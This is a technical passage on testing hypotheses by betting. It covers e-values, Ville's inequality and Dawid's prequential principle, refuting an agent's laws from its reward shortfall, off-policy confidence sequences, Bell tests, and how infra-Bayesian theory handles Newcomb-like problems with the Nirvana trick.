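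The guarantee can fail if the set lacks some of its limit points, as when a coin is fair and the hypothesis is that its probability of heads is greater than 1/2. Ram and Ramdas prove that the chance of ever rejecting the hypothesis is at most α, the same bound as for a true hypothesis, if for every number of tosses the set has a member too close to the truth to be distinguished from it with that many tosses.

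A false hypothesis can sometimes be refuted even when the truth is a limit of the distributions it allows. In one published example, the hypothesis is that a quantity is 0 half the time and 1/k otherwise, for some whole number k, but the quantity is in fact always 0. These distributions approach the truth as k grows, yet ten zeros in a row have probability 1/1,024 under every one of them. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for testability.

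If the observations aren't repeated draws, a set of probability distributions can be irrefutable even though every member gives the actual sequence probability zero. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that exactly one 1 will occur, at some unknown time, and the actual sequence is 0 forever. However many 0s a tester has seen, some member of the set gave them all probability one, so no bet that is acceptable under every member can have made money.

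Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2022) explain the problem in *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*. To profit from an event, a tester needs a stopping rule that always stops in finite time if the event happens but seldom stops under any member of the set. In the example, a rule that stops on an endless run of 0s must stop after some number m of them, so it is certain to stop under every member whose 1 comes later.

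Credal sets don't have this problem because they are closed. Closing the set adds the infinite sequence of 0s, which makes the hypothesis true.

### Judging a forecaster by the forecasts

In all these cases, we compared the hypothesis with a true distribution. The infra-Bayesian truth condition also presupposes one, since it holds when the actual distribution under each policy belongs to the set for that policy. A bettor's capital, however, depends only on the prices and the outcomes.

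Dawid turned this restriction into the prequential principle, according to which a forecaster should be judged only on the outcomes and the forecasts she actually issued. For example, a forecaster might give the first bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1, then forecast 0.9 for every later bit if the first is 1, and 0.1 if it is 0. If the first bit is 1 and so are 90% of the rest, her forecasts are excellent. But before the first bit, she gave every later bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1, so a test that compares the share of 1s with these initial probabilities would reject her. A second forecaster, who would have forecast 0.9 whatever the first bit was, would pass with the same forecasts.

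Dawid and Vovk used this kind of test in 1999 as an example of what the principle forbids. Significance levels typically violate it as well, because they depend on what the forecaster would have said after other histories. Dawid and Vovk also stated a stronger principle, which requires the probabilities that justify the verdict to hold whatever strategy produced the forecasts. Capital satisfies this principle too, since Ville's inequality applies to every such strategy. De Cooman and Hermans also score partial forecasts using only the situations that actually arose.

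The coin whose later tosses depend on the first shows a drawback of the principle. If the first toss lands tails, the fair-coin hypothesis is wrong about what would have happened after heads, but every later forecast it makes is correct. The hypothesis is false by the truth condition, yet a prequential judge would find no fault with it. Ignoring that error seems right for a forecaster, but less obviously right for an agent that could have chosen the other branch.

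In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says he is as confused about the principle now as when he introduced it. He calls it rather vague and more of a "meta-principle". He adds that in a purely game-theoretic setting nobody can avoid following it, because there is nothing else to compare the outcomes with.

Merging also has a version that requires no true distribution. In Vovk's (2007) *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, two forecasters predict the same outcomes, and a separate sceptic bets against each. The sceptics can coordinate their bets so that, whatever the outcome, the product of their capitals grows in every round by a factor of 1/ρ², where ρ is the affinity of the two forecasts.

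If one forecaster always says 0.5 and the other always says 0.6, ρ is about 0.995 and the product of the two sceptics' capital grows by about 1% a round. After 1,000 rounds it has grown roughly 25,700-fold, so at least one sceptic has multiplied their money by 160 or more. If 550 of the 1,000 outcomes are 1s, the sceptics end with about 150 and 172 times their starting money, which counts against both forecasters.

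Over an infinite sequence, at least one sceptic gets infinitely rich if the squared Hellinger distances between the two forecasters' forecasts have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite and the second forecaster fails, the first can be made to fail as well. Vovk assumes here that the second forecaster never rules out anything the first considers possible. We can therefore judge forecasters by how close they stay to one we trust, whose forecasts take the place of the true distribution.

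### Truth for a single sequence

Suppose the odd-numbered bits in the running example come from a program that deterministically turns a secret 256-bit key into an endless stream of bits. If the true distribution gives this sequence probability 1, the hypothesis that the odd-numbered bits are fair flips is false, and someone who has the key can double their money on every one.

Whether the hypothesis survives depends on the bettor's computing power. A bettor with unlimited computing power could divide the stake among all 2²⁵⁶ keys and would profit after about 256 odd-numbered bits. If the program is a good cipher, bettors with ordinary computers will never make a noticeable profit.

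Dawid similarly treats probabilities as relative to the information available. He sees no contradiction in believing that the world is deterministic at some very detailed level while using probabilities such as 0.5 given the information people have. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the odd-numbered bits are really fair without saying what the forecaster can know.

In forecasting, we can often replace the assumption that a hypothesis is true with the assumption that no bettor in some stated class refutes it. A typical theorem is that the forecasts converge with probability 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's theorem, some betting strategy gets infinitely rich whenever they don't converge. We can therefore conclude, without assuming the hypothesis is true, that the forecasts converge on every sequence where this strategy doesn't get infinitely rich. The class of bettors has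 to include this strategy. Partial hypotheses need an extra check because Ruf and colleagues showed that an event can have probability zero under every probability measure in a set without giving any bettor a way to profit.

An agent's guarantee is harder to translate because it concerns expected reward, and a single sequence contains only the reward the agent actually received.

### Disappointing reward as a refutation

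A bet on the reward itself closes most of this gap. The calculation here is original, but it uses a standard bet on the average of a bounded quantity. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) and *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) describe this bet.

Suppose the reward R in each round lies between 0 and 1. According to some law, an agent that follows a certain policy has an expected reward of at least v in every round, whatever happened before. A tester picks a number k between 0 and 1/(1 − v), and in each round multiplies their capital by

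1 + k(v − R).

1. The factor is smallest when R is 1. It is then 1 − k(1 − v), which isn't negative because k is at most 1/(1 − v).
2. Its expected value is 1 + k(v − expected reward). Under the law the expected reward is at least v, so this is at most 1.
3. The factor is therefore an e-variable, and the running product is a test supermartingale. If the law is true, the chance that the product ever reaches c is at most 1/c.

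An agent that keeps earning less than the law implies is thus collecting evidence against the law. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with v = 0.8, k = 1.25 and a true success rate of 0.6. Each failure then doubles the capital, and each success multiplies it by 0.75. The expected logarithm of the capital grows by 0.4 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.75, or about 0.105 a round, so the capital typically reaches 20,000 after about 95 rounds.

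The best k depends on the true success rate. It is the shortfall divided by v(1 − v).

| True success rate when v = 0.8 | Best k | Rounds to reach 20 | Rounds to reach 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.875 | 13 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 29 | 95 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 | 106 | 352 |
| 0.75 | 0.3125 | 406 | 1,342 |
| 0.79 | 0.0625 | 9,700 | 32,000 |

The first row matches the false law from the lever example, under which lever 1 pays with probability at least 0.8, when the true probability is 0.5. An agent that trusted this law and kept pulling lever 1 would typically have a twentyfold refutation after 13 pulls. A tester who guesses the shortfall badly may fail to refute a false law. With k = 1.25, the capital tends to shrink if the true rate is between about 0.71 and 0.8, even though the law is false in that range. Dividing the stake among several values of k protects against this.

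The expected reward has to be at least v in every round. If the law covers only the total for an episode of 100 rounds, the first 20 rewards could all be 0 without breaking it. In that case, the tester can make the same bet once per episode, with R as the episode's average reward.

The bet is also useful when it fails to make money. For x between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². It follows that if k is at most 1/2 and the capital is below c after n rounds, the average reward was higher than

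v − k − (ln c)/(kn).

With k = 0.017, n = 10,000 and c = 20, this is about v − 0.035. So if the tester hasn't multiplied their money by 20 after 10,000 rounds, the agent has earned at least that much per round on average. This holds for every sequence of rewards, random or not, even if the law is false. An agent that cares about the reward it actually receives can therefore rely on a law's survival nearly as well as on its truth.

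For the same reason, the bet doesn't detect errors that don't affect the reward. Suppose that, according to a law, lever 2 pays with probability at least 0.55 and a lamp beside it lights up half the time. In fact the lever pays with probability 0.6 and the lamp lights up 90% of the time. The law is false, but an agent that relies on it still pulls the better lever and earns more than 0.55 on average. The reward bet is therefore expected to lose money, and its chance of ever reaching c is at most 1/c, just as if the law were true. A bet on the lamp would typically reach 20,000 in 27 rounds.

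### Losing to rivals

An agent with a prior over several laws shifts weight among them instead of refuting any, and this can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose an agent considers only two laws, which give a coin probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 of landing heads, and starts by weighting them equally. The true probability is 0.9, and 90 of the first 100 tosses land heads.

Each law contains a single distribution, so the update follows Bayes' rule. The second law ends up with 1.4 million times the weight of the first, or more than 99.9999% of the total. But someone betting against the second law as if the probability were 0.9 would have multiplied their money by nearly 7 billion.

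Refutation is also relative in one sense, because Skeptic's capital is a likelihood ratio between the hypothesis and some rival. But anyone can propose the rival, whereas an agent's weights compare only its own laws. If those laws are all false, the agent learns from the weights only which of them is least bad.

A true law can also lose weight to a vaguer one. In the cases where the infra-Bayesian update uses upper probabilities, the vacuous law keeps its full weight whatever happens, while a law that makes the coin fair loses half of its weight with every toss. After 20 tosses, the ratio of the vacuous law's weight to the fair-coin law's has grown by a factor of about a million, even if the coin is fair. This would do no harm in the lever example, because the vacuous law guarantees a reward of 0 whichever lever the agent pulls and so doesn't affect the choice. But a law's weight is still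 a poor guide to whether the law is worth using.

### Rewarding specific hypotheses

The vacuous hypothesis is true and survives every bet, so neither criterion favours informative hypotheses. Dawid and Vovk discuss a similar case, in which forecasters announce an interval for the next outcome and give odds of at least 99 to 1 that the outcome will fall inside it. A natural test is whether at least 99% of outcomes fall inside the announced intervals in the long run. A forecaster can pass this test perfectly by always announcing the whole range of possible outcomes.

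Infra-Bayesian theory deals with this through the agent's reward. The guaranteed reward is set by the most favourable true law, so adding a vague law to a learnable class doesn't lower the guarantee to the level set by the vague law alone.

For forecasts, we can use each hypothesis to place bets as well as bet against it, as in Kosoy's market. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. The middle column of the table gives the capital of a tester who thinks the probability of heads is 0.7 and bets against the hypothesis. The last column gives the capital of a gambler who trusts the hypothesis and bets against a forecaster who always says 0.5. This gambler uses the probability in the hypothesis's range closest to 0.5.

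| Hypothesis about the probability of heads | Tester betting against it | Its own gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 | 430 |
| Exactly 0.7 | 1 | 3,700 |
| At least 0.9 | 4.7 million | 0.0008 |

The first three hypotheses do equally well in the middle column and differ only in the last. The false hypothesis in the bottom row is specific, but its gambler loses nearly everything.

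How much a gambler earns depends on the forecaster they bet against. If the forecaster always says 0.65, the gambler for "from 0.6 to 0.8" has no reason to bet, because 0.65 is within that range. The gambler for "exactly 0.7" would still profit, but would only multiply their money by about 1.8.

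## Refutation when the agent's actions affect what it observes

In most of the tests so far, the tester only watched the observations. An agent also influences what it observes, and may choose its actions in response to earlier results. This can leave false hypotheses untested, but it doesn't cause false refutations.

### Betting after the agent has acted

In each round of the extended game, the agent first chooses an action, using only the past and perhaps a coin of its own. Skeptic then sees the action and bets on the next observation at the prices the hypothesis sets for that action. Finally, Reality produces the observation.

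If the hypothesis is true, Skeptic's capital isn't expected to grow, whatever the history and the agent's next action. The capital is therefore a test supermartingale under every policy that depends only on the past, and Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false refutation as before.

Simple averages don't have this protection. Suppose a lever pays 1 with probability 0.5. An agent pulls it once, pulls it a second time only if the first pull paid, and then stops. The average payoff is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. Its expected value is 0.375, so it tends to underestimate the lever's mean payoff of 0.5. Now suppose Skeptic starts with capital 1 and bets half his capital on failure at each pull, at even odds. He ends with 1.5 if the first pull fails (probability 1/2), 0.75 if only the second fails (1/4) and 0.25 if both pay (1/4), so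 his expected capital is still 1.

The restriction to the past is essential. If somebody secretly tells the agent when the lever is about to pay, and the agent pulls it only then, Skeptic can double his money on every pull even though the lever is fair.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses bets of this kind to steer a robot. The controller starts with a safety margin large enough to cover any error in its model, and tests whether a smaller margin is enough. In a simplified example, the hypothesis is that the error exceeds the smaller margin with probability at least 10% at every step. A step without such an error multiplies the capital by 1.05, and a step with one multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 steps without a large error, the capital passes 20. If one large error occurs, the controller needs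 12 more steps without one for the capital to pass 20.

The test is valid even though the steering depends on everything the robot has seen. But it refutes only the claim that the risk was at least 10% at every step, so the risk may have been below 10% at one step and higher later. The robot also moves differently once it uses the smaller margin, which may change the errors. To rely on the result, Trakas and colleagues must assume a limit on how much the risk can rise.

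### Claims about actions the agent never takes

Suppose lever 1 pays 1 with probability 0.5 and lever 2 pays 1 with probability 0.9. The agent's only law has the right probability for lever 1 but gives lever 2 a probability of 0.3, so the agent pulls lever 1 every time. Skeptic can then bet only on lever 1, where the law is correct, and cannot profit from the error about lever 2. The law is never refuted, and the agent earns an average of 0.4 less per round than it would by pulling lever 2.

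False optimism is easier to correct than false pessimism, because the agent pulls a lever it overrates, and the reward-shortfall bet can then refute the law. If the agent underrates a lever, it avoids pulling it and doesn't get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

The agent's infra-regret under the pessimistic law is zero, because 0.5 is the best that any policy can guarantee under it. But suppose the agent also considers the true law that lever 2 gives a reward with probability at least 0.85. To have low infra-regret under that law, the agent needs an average reward close to 0.85, so it has to try lever 2.

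Appel and Kosoy design their algorithm around this trade-off. An action should either bring low regret or help distinguish the models. In the simplest version, the agent chooses action probabilities that keep regret low under every model that those actions would barely distinguish from its current estimate.

In the example, the estimate for lever 2 is 0.3, and its value in a rival model is 0.9. If the agent never pulls lever 2, the two models give identical forecasts, and the regret under the rival is 0.4 a round. If it pulls lever 2 with probability p, the average squared Hellinger distance between the forecasts is about 0.216p. With a tolerance of 0.01, pulling lever 2 in 5% of rounds is enough to separate the models. If the estimate is right, the regret from these pulls is only 0.01 a round.

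### The price of evidence

Exploring can mean giving up reward to get evidence. To test whether lever 2 gives a reward with probability 0.3, Skeptic can make a bet that triples his capital when the lever gives a reward and divides it by 7 when it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.9, he typically reaches 20,000 after about 13 pulls. If the probability is 0.3, the agent loses 2.6 in reward over those 13 pulls. If it is 0.9, the agent gains 0.4 in every later round, so the test is well worth doing for an agent with a thousand rounds ahead.

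An agent may have to risk disaster to get evidence that an action is safe. Suppose a law says that each pull of a lever has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and its rivals differ from it only on this point. Each safe pull multiplies Skeptic's capital by 1/0.99, so he needs 299 safe pulls to raise it from 1 to 20. If the law is true, the agent has only about a 5% chance of making that many pulls without a disaster.

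The same trade-off holds for any law of this kind. To refute it at level c, a tester must survive something that, under the law, they had at most a 1/c chance of surviving. A hundredfold refutation therefore requires taking a risk that is at least 99% under the law. A tester can avoid this only if the law also has consequences that are safe to check, such as what a warning light does or how a cheap copy of the machine behaves.

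The trap experiment by Aryal and colleagues has the same 1% risk. Their regret figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that in mostly safe worlds the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse lever 99 times. It therefore learned almost nothing about whether the better lever was safe. Learning more would have risked large losses, because each pull of a trapped lever loses 9.6 on average, while each pull of a safe one gains only 0.4.

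Strong evidence sometimes comes too late. In the example of the two doors that lock behind the agent, one step through the wrong door completely refutes a law, but the agent can no longer use what it has learned.

### Testing a policy without following it

An agent that chooses its actions at random, with known probabilities, can test claims about policies it isn't following. Suppose it pulls lever 1 with probability 0.9 and lever 2 with probability 0.1. Someone claims that a policy of pulling each lever half the time would earn at most 0.4 a round.

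To test this, Skeptic weights each reward by the action's probability under the other policy divided by its actual probability. The weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for lever 1 and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for lever 2. Rewards from lever 2 count for more because the agent collects them less often than the other policy would. The expected weighted reward is exactly what the other policy would earn, so Skeptic can multiply his capital each round by

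1 + k(weighted reward − 0.4),

where k is between 0 and 2.5. If the claim is true, this factor has an expected value of at most 1. If the levers actually pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the other policy earns 0.7. With k = 0.38, Skeptic typically reaches 20,000 after about 240 rounds. If the agent had followed the other policy itself, about 54 rounds would have been enough.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) uses betting strategies to find the range of values that the data haven't yet refuted. The guarantee covers all times at once, so a company can watch the range during an experiment and switch to a new policy as soon as the range shows it is better. The paper left open how quickly these ranges narrow. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, construct a range whose width after t rounds shrinks roughly like 1/√t if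 the weighted rewards are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance.

Their methods allow the agent to change its action probabilities as it learns, and don't require a known limit on the weights. For example, a trial might give a new treatment to one patient in 5, but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. The weights are 5 for most treated patients and 1,000 for a few. The width of the range depends on how much the weighted results actually vary, so the possibility of a weight of 1,000 doesn't by itself make the range too wide to be useful.

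Every action that the other policy might take must have a positive probability. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the current probability that it is the best one, meets this condition. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms don't, because they always take the action with the highest optimistic estimate and give the others probability zero.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues let rewards drift over time, but not in response to earlier actions. Suppose early doses of a drug make patients resistant to it. The weighted rewards then estimate what another policy would earn in the next round, given the doses patients have already had, not what it would have earned if the doctor had followed it from the beginning.

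### The Bell test

Physicists have used random actions to refute a very broad partial hypothesis. In a Bell test, two distant stations each receive one particle of a pair. An experimenter at the first station chooses setting 1 or 2, an experimenter at the second chooses setting 3 or 4, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. In one version of the CHSH (Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt) game, a trial is a win if the results are equal for settings 1 and 4, or opposite for any other pair of settings.

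According to a local hidden-variable theory, each pair of particles has predetermined results X₁, X₂, X₃ and X₄ for the four settings, and the choice at one station can't affect the result at the other. No such assignment wins with every pair of settings. Winning with settings 1 and 4 requires X₁ = X₄, while winning with the other three pairs requires X₁ ≠ X₃, X₃ ≠ X₂ and X₂ ≠ X₄. Since there are only two possible values, those three inequalities imply X₁ ≠ X₄. If the experimenters choose all four pairs with equal probability, the chance of winning is therefore at most 3/4.

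This hypothesis is partial because it doesn't specify the predetermined results, which may depend in any way on the earlier trials. It only sets the upper probability of a win in each trial at 3/4. Quantum mechanics allows a winning rate of up to (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854.

Skeptic's best fixed bet on wins multiplies his capital by 0.854/0.75, or about 1.14, after a win and by 0.146/0.25, or about 0.59, after a loss. At the quantum rate, the natural logarithm of his capital grows by about 0.032 per trial on average. His capital typically reaches 20 after about 93 trials and 20,000 after about 310.

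The argument fails if the settings are predictable, because the particles' predetermined results can then depend on the upcoming settings and win every trial. Partial predictability can also be enough. Suppose that before each trial, each setting can be guessed correctly with probability 0.62, independently of the other. Both guesses are then wrong with probability 0.38², or about 0.144. The predetermined results can be chosen to lose only in that case, so they win about 85.6% of the time, slightly more than the quantum rate.

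In *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments*, Nomura, Yamagata and Fujiwara (2026) turn such conditions into games between Scientists and Nature. In the first game, Nature fixes the hidden variable after learning the setting and result at the first station and the setting at the second. Scientists can become infinitely rich unless the frequencies match the quantum ones. Nature can make them match in this game, so the test doesn't rule out hidden variables. Nomura et al. add, without a separate proof, that the same is true if Nature can exploit a link between the settings and the hidden variable.

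In another game, Nature still sees the settings first but must reveal all four predetermined results. Scientists keep two running totals. The first grows without limit if the observed frequencies differ from the quantum ones, and the second if the predetermined results remain correlated with the settings. Nomura and colleagues prove that Nature can't keep both totals bounded.

The second total isn't strictly a bet, because it uses frequencies that already include the current trial. It can grow even if the settings and the predetermined results are independent. After two trials, for example, it is 2 if both the settings and the predetermined results changed and 1 otherwise, so its expected value is too high for Ville's inequality to apply. Nobody can calculate it in a real experiment either, because each trial reveals only two of the four results.

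A successful Bell test therefore refutes only the combination of locality and the assumption that the settings are unpredictable. Experimenters make the second assumption more plausible by choosing the settings with physical random number generators after the particles have been created. Anyone who keeps local hidden variables then has to claim that those variables are correlated with the generators' output.

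### When the environment responds to the policy

In a Bell test, only the settings actually chosen are supposed to matter, whereas in Newcomb's problem a predictor responds to the agent's policy. The agent can take an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take a transparent box as well (two-boxing). The opaque box contains money only if the predictor expected the agent to one-box.

In the version Aryal and colleagues simulate, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. Always one-boxing earns $10α on average, and always two-boxing earns $1 + $10(1 − α), so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.55. Their agent chooses correctly at every accuracy. But it knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the simulation tests how it decides rather than how it learns.

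Off-policy tests fail here. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 1 and the agent one-boxes with probability 0.9. The predictor then fills the opaque box in 90% of rounds, independently of what the agent does in that round. The agent averages $9 when it one-boxes and $10 when it two-boxes. The weighted rewards therefore give an estimate of $10 a round for always two-boxing, but that policy would earn only $1 because the predictor would stop filling the box. A Skeptic who used these weights could get rich betting against a true claim.

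To avoid this, Skeptic has to use the prices that the law sets for the policy the agent actually follows. A single run then tests only some claims.

| Claim | What it takes to test it |
|---|---|
| What happens under the agent's own policy | Following the policy |
| What another policy would earn next, if only actions matter | Known, positive probabilities for its actions |
| What another policy would earn, if a predictor reads the policy for each episode | Using that policy in some episodes |
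| What would have happened if the agent had followed another policy throughout | Impossible in a single run |

In the third case, the agent can try several policies, each for an episode. This becomes harder if the predictor looks far ahead. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a technical post from the early development of infra-Bayesian theory, requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now. A predictor who fills the box if the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds meets this condition, but one who fills it only if the agent will one-box forever does not. When the condition holds, an agent can find out how the environment responds to a policy by committing to it for a limited time.

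### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesian theory has to describe such predictors with sets of ordinary environments, which respond only to actions. The obvious set has one environment for each possible prediction, but an agent who considers the worst case over that set two-boxes, as the first two columns of figures show for the usual version with $1,000 and $1 million.

| Prediction built into the environment | One-box | Two-box | One-box, with Nirvana | Two-box, with Nirvana |
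|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | Infinite |
| The agent two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 | Infinite | $1,000 |
| Worst case | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The Nirvana trick gives the agent an infinite reward, called Nirvana, as soon as it acts against the prediction. The worst case is then always an environment where the prediction is correct, so the agent compares $1 million with $1,000 and one-boxes. The agent never expects to receive the infinite reward.

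*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with missing probability. A branch where the agent acts against the prediction gets probability zero, which represents a logical contradiction. Losses are never negative, so the missing branch adds nothing to the expected loss, and the worst case again excludes it. A learning agent with this law among its hypotheses has to end up one-boxing to keep its regret low when the problem repeats.

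A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* objected that the trick is just a disguised prior that assigns zero probability to wrong predictions. A respondent agreed for Newcomb's problem but not for counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays. An agent following evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for, would refuse once the coin had landed heads.

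An agent that always refuses also never tests the promise of $10,000. It gets nothing after tails whether the promise is genuine or not.

### Betting against a hypothesis with Nirvana in it

Betting that Nirvana won't happen can't refute such a hypothesis, even though nobody will ever observe an infinite reward. *Belief functions and decision theory* requires that, for every policy, at least one environment in the set avoids Nirvana completely. The upper probability of never reaching Nirvana is therefore 1, so the bet can't make money.

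Skeptic can still bet on ordinary observations. A one-boxing agent that finds the opaque box empty has refuted the hypothesis outright. Neither environment allows that observation, because the box is full in the environment where one-boxing was predicted, and the other environment sends a one-boxing agent to Nirvana.

In other problems, the mispredicted environments can weaken the test. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost the owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. A policy of paying after a letter costs $10,990 on average, including the damage, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000, so the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

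Suppose, however, that an owner's policy is to pay. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, this owner gets a letter whenever there are no termites. But the set also includes an environment in which the blackmailer predicts refusal. In that environment, there is a 99% chance of no termites and no letter, and a 1% chance of termites and a letter. If the letter comes, the owner pays and reaches Nirvana. A ticket on "no termites and no letter" therefore costs 0.99. If this outcome occurs in every round, Skeptic needs 299 rounds to reach 20, although a single such round contradicts perfect prediction.

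Environments that have any chance of Nirvana don't affect worst-case planning, but they still count toward upper probabilities. If Skeptic first removes those environments, the ticket costs nothing and one round is enough. Removing them makes the test sharper without affecting the agent's decisions, because the worst-case value of every policy stays the same.

Removing them doesn't help if the agent never observes the misprediction. In one version of transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and a perfect predictor fills the large one only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent one-boxes if the large box is full and two-boxes if it is empty. An environment that predicts two-boxing in both cases leaves the box empty. The agent then two-boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000. The prediction is wrong only about what the agent would do on seeing a full box.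 It never sees one, so it never reaches Nirvana.

If the box is always empty, this agent's record is the same as that of an agent who would always two-box. A Skeptic who sees only the actions and observations has no evidence that the predictor is wrong, but one who has also read the agent's policy can refute perfect prediction immediately, because the box should have been full.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* excludes such cases with a condition called pseudocausality. The problem must have an optimal policy π\* such that every policy whose possible histories are all compatible with π\* is also optimal. If this condition holds, the best loss in the infra-Bayesian version approaches the best loss in the original problem. Transparent Newcomb violates pseudocausality because always two-boxing leads only to an empty box, where the better policy would also two-box.

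A little noise solves the problem. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, the agent eventually sees a full box and can act against the prediction. The chance that a persistent misprediction stays hidden for 459 rounds is then below 1%. *Belief functions and decision theory* gives another solution, in which the agent occasionally explores by doing the opposite of what it intends. The predictor foresees this and fills the box when it expects exploration to make an agent that intends to two-box one-box instead. This reveals the mismatch between the agent's real intention and the predicted one.
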